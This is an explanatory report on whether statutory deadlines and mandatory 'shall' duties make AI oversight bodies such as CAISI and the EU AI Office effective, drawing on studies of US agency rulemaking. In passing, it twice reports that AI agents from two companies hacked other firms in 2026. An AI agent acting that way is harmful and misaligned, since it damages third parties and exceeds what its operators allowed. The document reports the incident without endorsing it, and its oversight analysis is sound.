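# Do statutory deadlines and mandates make new AI oversight bodies effective?

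## AI oversight bodies and what it means for one to be effective

An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, advises on, supervises or regulates artificial intelligence, whether or not it can issue binding rules. Most are only a few years old. Each has a charter, meaning the law, executive order or administrative decision that creates it and sets its duties, powers, leadership, funding and lifespan. Legislators often write mandates and statutory deadlines into a charter. A mandate is a duty that the body "shall" carry out, as opposed to something it "may" do. A statutory deadline is a date in the law by which the body must start or finish an action. There is a good deal of evidence on whether such instructions work in older agencies, mostly American ones, but little so far on AI bodies.

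### A testing institute, a regulator and an officer

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US testing and standards institute for AI. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Bills in Congress that concern the center still call it CAISI.

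The executive branch set up the center, and Congress still had not formally authorized it in 2026, when members of the House circulated a draft bill to write it into law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, prioritizing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. None of these tasks allows it to compel a company to hand over a model. NIST also expects the center to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments,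 an unusual task for a body commonly described as a safety tester.

The European Commission's AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator with enforcement powers, and its legal basis is a statute, the European Union's AI Act. The office applies the Act to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman told journalists in September that the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

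The office began using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. It is less clear how far the powers reach. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other firms in 2026, and the office has been looking into both companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

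Chief AI Officers are officials inside existing US agencies who answer for how their own agency uses AI and have no authority over AI companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and a 2024 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told agencies to appoint them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a new memorandum that April kept the position. The position rests on White House instructions, which a president can change without a vote in Congress. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counted 80 agencies that had publicly named an officer by October 2024. In 89% of cases the officer already held another principal post, such as chief information officer, and only one agency had recruited from outside government.

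### Why legislatures set dates

Legislators delegate technical subjects to agencies because the agencies will come to know more about them than legislators do. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) base their account of deadlines on this fact in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, a legal and statistical study of US agencies. Congress usually cannot write the content of a rule in advance, and trying to do so with a long list of narrow restrictions would waste the expertise for which it delegated the task. It can still control how the agency decides, by requiring notices, hearings and public comment, and when the agency decides, by setting deadlines. Gersen and O'Connell found that legal scholars had studied procedure exhaustively but timing hardly at all.

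The AI Act also sets general duties for providers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice in three chapters. Providers may sign the code or show compliance another way. The EU's legislators could set the date for enforcement to begin without knowing what a sound evaluation of a 2026 model would look like.

Political scientists and economists treat the relationship between a legislature and an agency as a principal-agent problem. A principal asks an agent to act on its behalf, but the agent knows things the principal does not and may want something different. In the model Gersen and O'Connell use, the principal corresponds roughly to Congress, the agent to an agency, and a third actor, the monitor, to a court. Congress has to decide whether to delegate, how much freedom over substance to allow, which procedures to require, and how far the court may enforce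 those terms. A deadline helps with the last two decisions because it restricts the agency's procedure and gives the court something definite to enforce, which a phrase like "within a reasonable time" does not.

*Agency Delays* (Sant'Ambrogio 2011) collects reasons for agency drift, the term for agency action that departs from what the enacting legislators wanted. Staff may put an unfamiliar task behind work they already know how to do, disagree with the task, or see it as foreign to the agency's mission. An agency short of money relies on the companies it regulates for information. It also has reason to avoid a fight with them, because a well-organized industry can complain to Congress and have the agency's budget or mandate cut. In the extreme case, called capture, the industry effectively controls the agency. Delay is an easy form of drift because an agency that moves slowly never has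 to say that it refuses.

Presidents can cause drift as well. Under George W. Bush, the Environmental Protection Agency took four years to deny a petition asking it to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Supreme Court ordered the agency in 2007 to reconsider, but it left the decision to the next administration.

All of these pressures can act on an AI body, and dependence on industry probably weighs more heavily there than elsewhere, because CAISI can examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. The comparison is weaker for the principal, because Congress wrote no charter for CAISI and the executive branch sets its tasks. When the center stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, members of Congress were left to ask questions from outside, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

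The same premise also weakens the argument for deadlines, because legislators who know too little to write the rule may also know too little to say how long it will take. Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025) describes Congress as having to guess. A date that is too early pulls staff off other work or produces a weaker decision, and one that is too late lets a known harm continue. When an agency misses a date, Congress can't tell why from the miss alone. Gersen and O'Connell concede that Congress will generally find it harder to tell good delay from bad delay than good regulation from bad. Sant'Ambrogio considers some delay desirable, so long as the extra time yields a decision closer to what Congress wanted.

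### From statute to final rule, and what a testing institute produces instead

Most of the measured evidence on deadlines concerns binding rules, and the route from a US statute to such a rule is long. In the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker accident, Congress ordered the Coast Guard to issue standards within one year for devices that monitor the level and pressure in oil tanks. A rule of this kind usually goes through the following steps.

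1. The agency assigns staff, gathers evidence, compares alternatives and drafts a text.
2. If the rule is a significant one, the draft goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews the regulations of executive agencies and can send them back.
3. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
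4. Members of the public send in written comments, commonly over a period of 30 to 60 days, and the agency has to answer the significant ones.
5. The agency revises the text, submits it to the White House office again if the rule is significant, and publishes the final rule with an explanation. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.
6. People or companies whom the rule harms may sue, and a court may strike the rule down if it finds it "arbitrary, capricious" or contrary to law.

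Lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment rulemaking, and its core requirements come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that expects to defend its rule in court has good reason to collect more evidence and answer more comments than it otherwise would, and both take time. An agency with "good cause" can move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Statutory deadlines may require an agency either to start or to finish an action, as Wu notes, so an agency can propose a rule on time and still issue the final version years late.

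A testing institute produces evaluations, guidance and reports, none of which binds a company. In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In November it published a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), that is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows, and the concern is help with things like chemical weapons. The comment period resembles one in a rulemaking, but the finished document will be advice that companies may ignore and have little reason to challenge in court. Without the threat of litigation, an institute should find it easier than a regulator to meet a publication date, but it also lacks one outside check on the quality of its work.

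What counts as good work also differs. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark (a standardized test for AI models) that it had developed with the center under a research agreement. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They answered in most cases even when they had recognized that a question might be dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale is keeping the questions out of circulation because models learn widely available tests and their scores then mean little. The value of such a test depends on whether the questions are new to the models and whether they track real danger. A law requiring publication of a chemistry benchmark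 within a year would ensure neither. No such law existed, and DualChem appeared about twenty months after Scale and the center announced their partnership.

Fixed deadlines also suit evaluations less well than rules. A late rule is still useful, though less so the later it comes. An evaluation of a new model is most useful shortly before or after the company releases it, and legislators writing a charter cannot know when that will be. Deadlines therefore suit a testing institute's guidance and annual reports better than its testing, unless the charter counts the days from when the institute receives a model.

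### Delivery, quality and effect

People can mean three things when they call an oversight body effective. Delivery is whether the body did the required work on time. Quality is whether the work was good. Effect is whether the work changed anything, such as a company's conduct or a government's decision. A body can succeed on any one of these measures and fail on another.

The agencies with Chief AI Officers show that an agency can meet a deadline without producing a good plan. The 2024 memorandum required agencies to publish plans for complying with it. Of the 24 main departments and agencies, 19 posted their plans by the deadline and the rest followed within several weeks. That was a marked improvement on an earlier order on AI, under which only 12% of the agencies concerned had published the required plans. But of the 42 plans that Stanford HAI examined, 25 reported internal guidance on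 generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight mechanisms, and only 9 explained how the safeguards worked. Some agencies may have safeguards that they did not describe, but the plans were meant to describe them.

CAISI's experience in 2026 suggests that an oversight body can finish its work in time and still have little effect. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and the center's head at the time was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Yet the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes that outcome to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen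 to the center.

Legal power may not be what makes a testing body effective. Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI's closest counterpart, also has no direct regulatory powers, yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This comparison counts only findings that companies chose to credit publicly, so it may understate CAISI's contribution. Still, it suggests that access, staff and standing within government can give a testing body some effect without the power to compel companies.

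Outsiders sometimes cannot judge quality. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models in August 2026 but had still not released it the following month. Officials can count the framework as delivered even though outsiders cannot assess it.

Nearly all studies of deadlines and mandates measure delivery, mostly because it is the easiest to measure. The due date is in the statute and the completion date is in the Federal Register, so researchers can calculate how early or late thousands of rules were. Measuring quality requires expert judgment of each rule, or a stand-in such as whether the agency took public comments or whether the rule survived in court. Measuring effect is harder still, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without the rule. A finding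 that deadlines make agencies faster therefore doesn't show whether the faster rules were sound or protected anybody.

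## Writing the body's duties into law

Before setting dates, anyone who charters an oversight body has to decide whether a legislature will create it by statute or a president or minister will create it by executive act. They also have to decide whether the text will require the body to do something ("shall") or only permit it to ("may"). Older US agencies offer evidence on both choices.

### Statute or executive act

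Creating a body by executive action is quicker than passing a law. The executive branch set up CAISI without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The executive can also change a body's tasks as quickly as it set them. If CAISI's managers decide that AI agents now matter more than chatbots, they can change the testing program without new legislation. This flexibility is useful because the leading models change several times a year. But the next administration has the same freedom, which President Trump used when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

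Federal law also limits how US agencies are funded. *Appropriations or authorizations required for agencies in existence*, a provision published by GovInfo, bars an agency more than a year old from paying its expenses with money otherwise available unless Congress has specifically appropriated or authorized it. A president cannot restart the one-year period by closing a body and opening a similar one, because the law dates the new body from the start of the old one. The limit probably matters less to CAISI, an office inside an agency that Congress already funds, than it would to a free-standing AI commission that a president created by order.

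Outsiders can do little to enforce an executive order. US orders usually end with a clause, like the one in the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), saying that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials neglect a duty set by such an order, it is up to the president and his staff to respond. A statute can give outsiders grounds to sue, although courts will enforce only some kinds of statutory duty.

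That same order, of February 2025, made statutory duties more valuable to the bodies that had them. President Trump directed four small bodies, including the US Institute of Peace, to eliminate their "non-statutory components and functions" and reduce the rest to the "minimum presence and function required by law". Work that a body did by custom or on an earlier president's instructions had to end wherever the law allowed. The head of each body had 14 days to report which of its functions the law required.

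A second order in March 2025 applied the same formula to seven more agencies. Twenty-one states sued over four of them, which support museums and libraries, help minority-owned businesses, mediate labor disputes and coordinate policy on homelessness. That November, the chief judge of the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled for the states (McConnell, 2025, *Memorandum and Order*).

The government had relied on *Lincoln v. Vigil*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a clinical program for children. McConnell thought the comparison failed. Congress had never authorized the children's program by statute, had paid for it out of a lump sum that the service could spend as it chose, and had not said how to staff or run it. But it had created all four agencies by statute, given each its own appropriation, and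 set rules for its staffing and work.

CAISI is more like the children's program than like the four agencies, because it is a unit of a larger agency and has no statute of its own. A commerce secretary who closed it would probably have a good defense in court.

The statutes did not prevent disruption at the four agencies, however. After the March order, their leaders dismissed, reassigned or put on leave nearly all the staff, and the court did not intervene until May. In October the Commerce Department sent layoff notices to 24 employees of the minority business agency, although the judge had ordered it to restore the staff it had removed. The department withdrew the notices after Congress passed a spending law that nullified layoffs made during that autumn's government shutdown. The government appealed the November ruling in January 2026. The museum and library agency dropped out of the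 appeal in April, and the rest of the case was still awaiting argument when the Oregon Department of Justice last updated *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies*. The ruling is therefore good evidence that a statute gives a body a remedy, but weaker evidence that the remedy arrives in time or survives appeal.

Lawmakers sometimes turn to a statute only after a looser arrangement has gone wrong. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to use the annual defense bill to write into law the role of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the main system for tracking software vulnerabilities. The plan followed a contracting failure the year before. An AI testing institute is in a similar position if other agencies and companies rely on its evaluations while its existence depends on a department's goodwill.

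Legislators can put the body's existence and a few core duties into statute and leave its methods and yearly priorities to the executive. In a parliamentary system, the government normally has a majority and can pass or repeal a statute more easily, so a statute is quicker to obtain but protects the body less.

### What became of 390 laws

Congress usually gives rulemaking power to a department's secretary, sometimes requiring a rule and sometimes only permitting one. Yackee and Yackee, in *From Legislation to Regulation* (2016), measured how often each kind of grant led to a rule. They studied the US Interior Department partly because of the variety of its work, which includes managing parks, public lands, wildlife and mining and administering Indian affairs.

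Yackee and Yackee searched the statute books for every law between 1947 and 1987 that gave the department new power to make rules, and found 390. They classed a law as mandatory if at least one of its grants of power used "shall" or "must" to require the department to issue rules, and as permissive otherwise. They classed a grant as permissive, even if it used "shall", when the duty applied only if the secretary judged that certain circumstances held, since the secretary could avoid the duty by judging otherwise. They then collected the rules that the department had proposed through notice and comment by 1990, together with the final versions, and matched them to laws using the statutory citations that agencies must include in each proposed rule. They counted a law as having produced a response if at least one final rule cited it.

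| Laws giving the Interior Department power to make rules | Number | With at least one final rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1947–1987 | 390 | 160 | 41% |
| Mandatory | 72 | 45 | 63% |
| Permissive | 318 | 115 | 36% |
| All, 1947–1980 only | 335 | 140 | 42% |
| Mandatory | 54 | 36 | 67% |
| Permissive | 281 | 104 | 37% |

The 41% figure overstates disobedience, because four in five of the laws permitted the department to make rules without requiring it to. The mandatory laws are a better test of obedience, and 27 of the 72 produced no final rule. Some laws might have looked neglected when the department was merely slow, since a law passed in 1987 had only three years to produce a proposal before the data ended. The lower half of the table therefore drops the laws passed after 1980, which gives every remaining law at least ten years and barely changes the shares.

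Mandatory laws may also differ from permissive ones in other ways that affect whether a rule follows. Yackee and Yackee tried to separate these influences with a logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. In simplified form the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bM + other terms

where p is the probability that a law leads to at least one final rule, and M is 1 for a mandatory law and 0 for a permissive one. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of a rule. The other terms stand for features such as the law's length, its number of co-sponsors, how often scholars cite it and whether it contains a deadline. Some versions add the political situation and the department's workload, staff and budget.

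In the basic version b is 0.754, so a command multiplies the odds of a rule by about 2.1 (e^0.754). With everything else at its average, the predicted probability of a rule rises from 37.6% for a permissive law to 56.2% for a mandatory one. The effect was statistically significant in all six versions, and the increase ranged from 18.5 to 26 percentage points. The basic version's increase of 18.6 points is smaller than the raw gap of 26 points in the table, which suggests that part of that gap comes from other differences between the laws.

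The result for deadlines is weaker. Only 27 of the 390 laws set one, none of them before 1967. In two of the three versions that use the whole period, a deadline raised the odds of a rule by a factor of 2.4 or 3.7, and the predicted probability by 22 or 31 percentage points. These effects are at least as large as those of a command, but with so few laws, they were significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. The basic version found no significant effect. Calculated from its standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.4 estimate runs from about 0.85, a slight reduction in the odds, to about 7. The data support the view that deadlines help, as Gersen and O'Connell also found, but don't show how much.

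The department's workload mattered too. For each additional rule it proposed in the year a law passed, the odds that the law would ever produce a final rule fell by about 4%. Ten more proposals that year would cut the odds by roughly a third.

The 63% figure seems to overstate obedience to the law. Yackee and Yackee did not look at what the rules said, so a weak rule that defeated the law's purpose counted the same as a strong one. One rule was enough even if the law had ordered several. Agencies also rarely say which part of a law they are relying on, so a rule that used a permission could make it look as if the department had obeyed a command elsewhere in the same law. Smaller errors lower the estimate, since about 6% of proposed rules cited no law and the count left out anything the department did through guidance or formal hearings.

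The study's narrow scope is the bigger problem for AI bodies. It covers only the Interior Department, its data on proposals end in 1990, and Yackee and Yackee excluded laws that asked only for things like reports to Congress, which are closer to a testing institute's work. The figures are more relevant to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office, though that office works under a different legal system. An institute, with less to fear from lawsuits, would probably comply with its mandates more often than the Interior Department did, but no one has counted this for AI bodies.

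### Whether the command causes the action

Telling an agency that it "shall" do something, rather than that it "may", probably changes what it does, because ignoring a command breaks the law. People who want a required rule can petition for it and then sue. Members of Congress can point to the text at a hearing or when they set the budget. Agency officials who need staff for the task can say that the law requires the work. The 2025 reduction orders add another reason, since a president can more easily abolish work that the law only permits.

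Legislators do not choose between "shall" and "may" at random, however. They may write "shall" because a program cannot run without a rule, for instance when the law leaves a key term for the secretary to define. They may write it at the request of officials who already intend to act, or because they care a great deal about the subject and would have pressed the agency anyway. In each case the work was already likely to happen, so the command does little to cause it. Yackee and Yackee controlled for a law's importance with stand-ins such as co-sponsors and scholarly citations, but these do not measure what the department itself wanted to do.

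The bias could also run the other way. If Congress reserves mandates for agencies it expects to delay, the mandatory laws will include the hardest cases and the regression will understate the effect of a mandate. The study cannot separate these possibilities. A better test would compare similar duties where something unrelated to the agency's wishes, such as a late drafting compromise, determined whether the wording was mandatory.

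Statutory commands often fail. The department went twenty years or more without issuing some of the rules that Congress required, while it kept issuing rules that Congress had only permitted. Yackee and Yackee take this as a sign that a shortage of money and staff was not the main cause, since the department evidently had the capacity to write rules. Their inference is plausible but not conclusive, because the neglected rules may have needed more money and staff than the others, and their own finding on workload suggests that capacity mattered.

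About 69% of the mandatory laws led at least to a proposed rule and 63% led to a final one, so in roughly 22 of the 27 failures the department never published a proposal. This counts against the theory that court challenges and White House review keep agencies from finishing rules, unless the prospect of them discourages agencies from starting. The remaining explanation is that officials disagreed with the task. They may even have had the support of a later Congress that no longer wanted what an earlier one had ordered, which Yackee and Yackee call the "two Congresses" problem.

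AI bodies are very vulnerable to that problem. Political views of CAISI's purpose have already shifted since it was founded as a safety institute, and a duty imposed by one Congress may have little support in the next. Even so, a drafter has little reason to write "may" for work that the legislature wants done. Mandatory wording is no harder to write, probably helps somewhat, and gives outsiders a standard by which to judge the body.

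### Drafting a duty that outsiders can check

A duty is checkable if someone without access to the body's files can tell whether the body has performed it. To make a duty checkable, the wording has to specify who must act, on what, what document they must produce, and where it must be published.

A specific number can make a duty easier to enforce in court. The Interagency Council on Homelessness, one of the four agencies in the Rhode Island case, is required by statute to employ "not less than 5" regional coordinators. In a reorganization plan, its leaders said it needed at least thirteen staff to meet its legal duties, but a few weeks later they cut it to two. McConnell compared that number with the statute's minimum and held that the cut was contrary to law. If Congress had required "adequate regional staff", the government could have argued about what was adequate.

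Suppose that a charter says "The Center shall promote trustworthy AI." The verb is mandatory, yet nobody could show that the Center had failed. A conference and a web page would count as promotion, and a critic who thought them worthless would have nothing in the text to cite. Vague wording of this kind has a poor record in practice, as Stanford researchers found when they traced US mandates on AI that went unfulfilled. A checkable version might read:

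> The Director of the Center shall test the ten general-purpose AI models most widely used in the United States for their ability to help a person carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. For each model, the Director shall write a report that names the version tested, describes the tests, and states the results and their main uncertainties. The Director shall publish each report on the Center's website, citing this section and omitting only details that would help an attacker. The Director shall also send the full text to the committees of Congress that oversee the Center. If the Center cannot obtain a model, the Director shall publish a notice explaining why.

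The clause names the Director because the alternatives leave more discretion over who does the work. Congress nearly always addresses its commands to the secretary of a department, which Yackee and Yackee interpret as a way to let the department reorganize. That freedom is a risk for a new AI body, since a secretary could give the testing to another office and leave the Center with nothing to do.

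The clause sets the number of models at ten so that the Director cannot choose only easy ones. A duty to test "such models as the Director considers appropriate" would be one of the conditional commands that Yackee and Yackee classed as permissive. The clause requires testing only of models already in wide use, because CAISI has no power to compel a company to hand over an unreleased one. If a legislature orders a body to do something it has no power to do, the body will miss the duty and the legislature will learn nothing from the failure. The last sentence of the clause makes refusals public.

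The document and its place of publication matter because they let other people track whether the duties are met. Yackee and Yackee could trace 390 laws over four decades only because agencies publish proposed rules in one journal and cite the law behind them. Guidance and test results appear on agency websites, where pages move and disappear, and they often cite no law. This is the reason for requiring each report to cite the section of the law that called for it.

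The list of such duties should be short. Selin (2013) argues in a working paper on US agencies that limited time, money and staff force an agency with many missions to put some ahead of others. Selin adds that the way Congress organizes oversight makes it hard for Congress to give an agency coherent direction about which missions come first. A charter with twenty mandates therefore in effect lets the body's managers choose which ones to perform. The workload result from the Interior Department, where new laws fared worse in busy years, fits this account.

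The clause still has no date in it, so the Director could comply by publishing the first report in ten years' time.

### What the precise version loses

The rewritten duty is much narrower than the original. "Trustworthy" can cover a model's reliability, its treatment of different groups of people and its handling of personal data, and the new clause mentions none of these. A legislator who wanted all of them could fairly object that the drafter has replaced the goal with a smaller one that is easier to count. Managers will also tend to assign staff to the ten reports, because outsiders will look for those.

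The loss grows as the technology changes. The clause applies to models, but the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other firms in 2026 were models working with tools, and what an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model. The Center could publish sound reports on ten models and still miss this danger. The clause also names three kinds of harm, and a fourth could become urgent before Congress amended the clause.

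The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a law firm that campaigns for tighter limits on agencies, examined the statutes behind major US regulations in two separate years. It concluded that Congress can and often does give agencies detailed instructions, but almost never sets a value that depends on technical fact-finding. For example, a statute might direct an agency to limit lead in drinking water, but would hardly ever set the permitted concentration itself. An AI charter can do the same by specifying the report and leaving the choice of tests, pass marks and benchmarks to the body. Wording such as "the ten most widely used" also stays current longer than a list of names or a fixed score, because it refers to whatever people are using at the time.

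Vague wording can help a body take on new work. Under a duty to "promote trustworthy AI", a director who wanted to start testing agents could claim that the law already covered it. But a director who wanted to do as little as possible could rely on the same words, and so could an administration that was cutting every function to the legal minimum. Vague duties are therefore useful while a body's leaders are committed and its government is friendly, and precise duties matter most when they are not.

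A drafter can combine the narrow command with a broad permission, saying that the Director "may" also test any other AI system for any serious risk to the public. This gives the body legal authority to test new kinds of system as the technology changes. But a president who wants only the legal minimum could still stop that work, and judging by the Interior Department's record, permissions go unused more often than not. The law could also require the Director to review the categories of harm and the kinds of system that the Center tests, and to publish either the changes or the reasons for making none, so that outsiders can check whether the list is being updated. The Center could still meet that duty by reprinting the old list with a paragraph of reasons, and only a reader who knew the field would notice that the reasons were poor.

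## Setting the deadlines

Statutory deadlines tend to speed up an agency's work somewhat, but agencies still miss them about half the time. Both findings come from US agencies writing binding rules.

### How often agencies meet their dates

Congress sets deadlines for fairly few rules, about 8% of the rulemakings in the records that Gersen and O'Connell assembled. According to figures Wu quotes from their study, agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for significant rules. Gersen and O'Connell still concluded that deadlines generally make agencies faster, though only modestly. Both findings can be true, because a rule that was due after one year and appeared after two might have taken three without a deadline.

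*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers more than 4,320 statutory deadlines for 58 agencies between 1995 and 2014. The deadlines come from the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of the rules that agencies are planning or writing. Only 2,684 had enough information to judge whether the agency met them. Agencies met 47.4% of those, a much worse record than they had with deadlines set by courts.

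The count favors agencies in two ways. Atherley treated an interim final rule as equal to a final rule issued after public comment. Where an agency reported only the month, Atherley assumed that it had acted on the first and that the deadline fell on the fifteenth. The agencies also supplied the due dates, and nobody knows how they did on the 1,600 or so deadlines without usable data.

Compliance varied widely between departments and between years. Over the whole period, the Environmental Protection Agency met 64.5% of its deadlines and the Interior Department 63%, while Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met about 40%. This table gives the percentage of deadlines met by the four departments and agencies that together had more than half of all the deadlines.

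| Department or agency | 1996–2000 | 2001–2004 | 2005–2008 | 2009–2012 | 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 60.4 | 53.6 | 65.8 | 52.2 | too few |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 76.2 | 48.1 | 64.5 | 40.0 | 28.6 |
| Health and Human Services | 62.5 | 50.9 | 63.5 | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| Transportation | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 | 40.0 |

Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has a steadier record than the others, but that record covers the department's rules, not tests of AI models.

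The number of deadlines does not explain why agencies meet a much larger share in some years than in others. They met more than 70% of 188 deadlines in 2000 but fewer than 35% of 180 in 2011. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from two very large laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, which ordered many complicated new rules within a few years. Dodd-Frank alone required more than 400 rules, and Wu reports that agencies had written 224 by May 2023, some of them not yet final. Some of the legislators and regulators involved later said the deadlines were too short.

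A published compliance rate also depends on what the researcher counts. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found in 2005 that the Environmental Protection Agency had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act, or 76%. Atherley's figure for the same agency implies that it missed only about a third. The auditors counted the requirements of a single ambitious statute, whereas Atherley combined such requirements with routine reviews and responses to petitions. The auditors' figure is probably the better guide for someone chartering a new body, because a new charter also imposes many unfamiliar duties at once.

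### Why rules with and without deadlines are hard to compare

Comparing rules that had deadlines with rules that did not is a misleading way to measure what a deadline does, because Congress does not assign deadlines at random. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set them for more important rules, and that the great majority fall on a handful of agencies. Important rules attract more comments, analysis and opposition, so they would take longer even without a deadline. Congress also has more reason to set a deadline for an agency that it expects to stall.

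A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a deadline cuts the time for an important rule from 900 days to 800, and for an ordinary rule from 400 days to 350. Suppose also that 80% of rules with deadlines are important, compared with 20% of rules without them. The average for rules with deadlines is 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 350 = 710 days, and the average for the others is 0.2 × 900 + 0.8 × 400 = 500 days. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that deadlines slow agencies down by 210 days.

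Statistical adjustment can remove part of this error if the data record how important each rule was. Researchers usually rely on the government's own "significant" label, which is a poor measure of how hard the affected companies will fight or how much the agency dislikes the task.

Other biases make deadlines look more effective than they are. An agency with a fixed staff can meet a deadline by moving people off work that has none, which Gersen and O'Connell call reshuffling resources. Rules without deadlines then take longer, which widens the gap between them and rules with deadlines even if the agency's total output doesn't rise. Setting a deadline for one of an institute's tasks will therefore probably delay the others.

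Congress also sets deadlines at times when agencies were likely to hurry anyway. MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, studied laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014. Congress imposed more rulemaking deadlines under unified government, when one party held the presidency and both chambers. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still when the rule had a deadline. MacDonald and McGrath's explanation is that a majority that may lose the next election wants its policies finalized before its opponents can redirect the agency. On this account, a deadline works partly because the people who set it are still in power to press for it. An AI charter passed late in a period of unified government would soon lose that support.

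Two studies seem to show that deadlines don't help at all. In *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda*, Groseclose (1994) followed the Environmental Protection Agency's Clean Air Act rules through seven editions of the Regulatory Agenda, from October 1989 to October 1992, in which the agency had to publish its estimated dates for each proposal and final rule. It missed 86% of its estimated dates for proposals, by almost five months on average. Forty-four percent of the rules had a statutory deadline, and the agency postponed and missed its estimates for these about as often as for the rest. Groseclose concluded that Congress could not use deadlines to control which rules the agency put first.

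That conclusion goes further than the data support. Groseclose measured how far each rule slipped from the agency's forecast, and a rule can slip as often as other rules and still come out sooner than it otherwise would have. The period also included the 1990 amendments to the Act, which gave the agency a lot of new work.

The second study, by Lavertu and Yackee (2012), found that deadlines can be associated with more delay. According to Atherley's summary, they explain that agencies set overly optimistic target dates for rules with statutory deadlines and then miss them. An official can hardly publish a forecast that admits the agency will break the law, so the agency forecasts that it will meet the deadline while working at its usual pace. This is good evidence that a tight deadline distorts an agency's planning, but weaker evidence that it slows the work.

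The remaining disagreement is about why agencies miss deadlines. In *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, Bertelli and Doherty (2019) examine every rule with a statutory deadline in the Agenda from 1995 to 2012 and treat missed deadlines as a management problem. Agency leaders have more required rules than they can finish, so they prioritize according to what is politically feasible and what their staff can handle. They often miss the statutory deadline but issue the rule before the next major election. Both constraints apply to AI bodies, which are small and work on a subject where political priorities change quickly. Legislators can at least control how many deadlines they set. A 1984 law on hazardous waste set at least 44 for the Environmental Protection Agency (Mastrodimos 2023), too many for its managers to make each one a top priority.

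### What haste does to the quality of the work

Agencies can save time by shortening the rulemaking procedure. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to be interim final rules, which take effect before the public comments on them. When a statute sets a deadline, many courts excuse an agency for skipping a required step, and some review the content of the rule less closely. An agency that would rather avoid public comment therefore has some reason to welcome a tight deadline. Losing those comments could be serious for an AI regulator, because companies and outside researchers know things about the newest models that its own staff do not.

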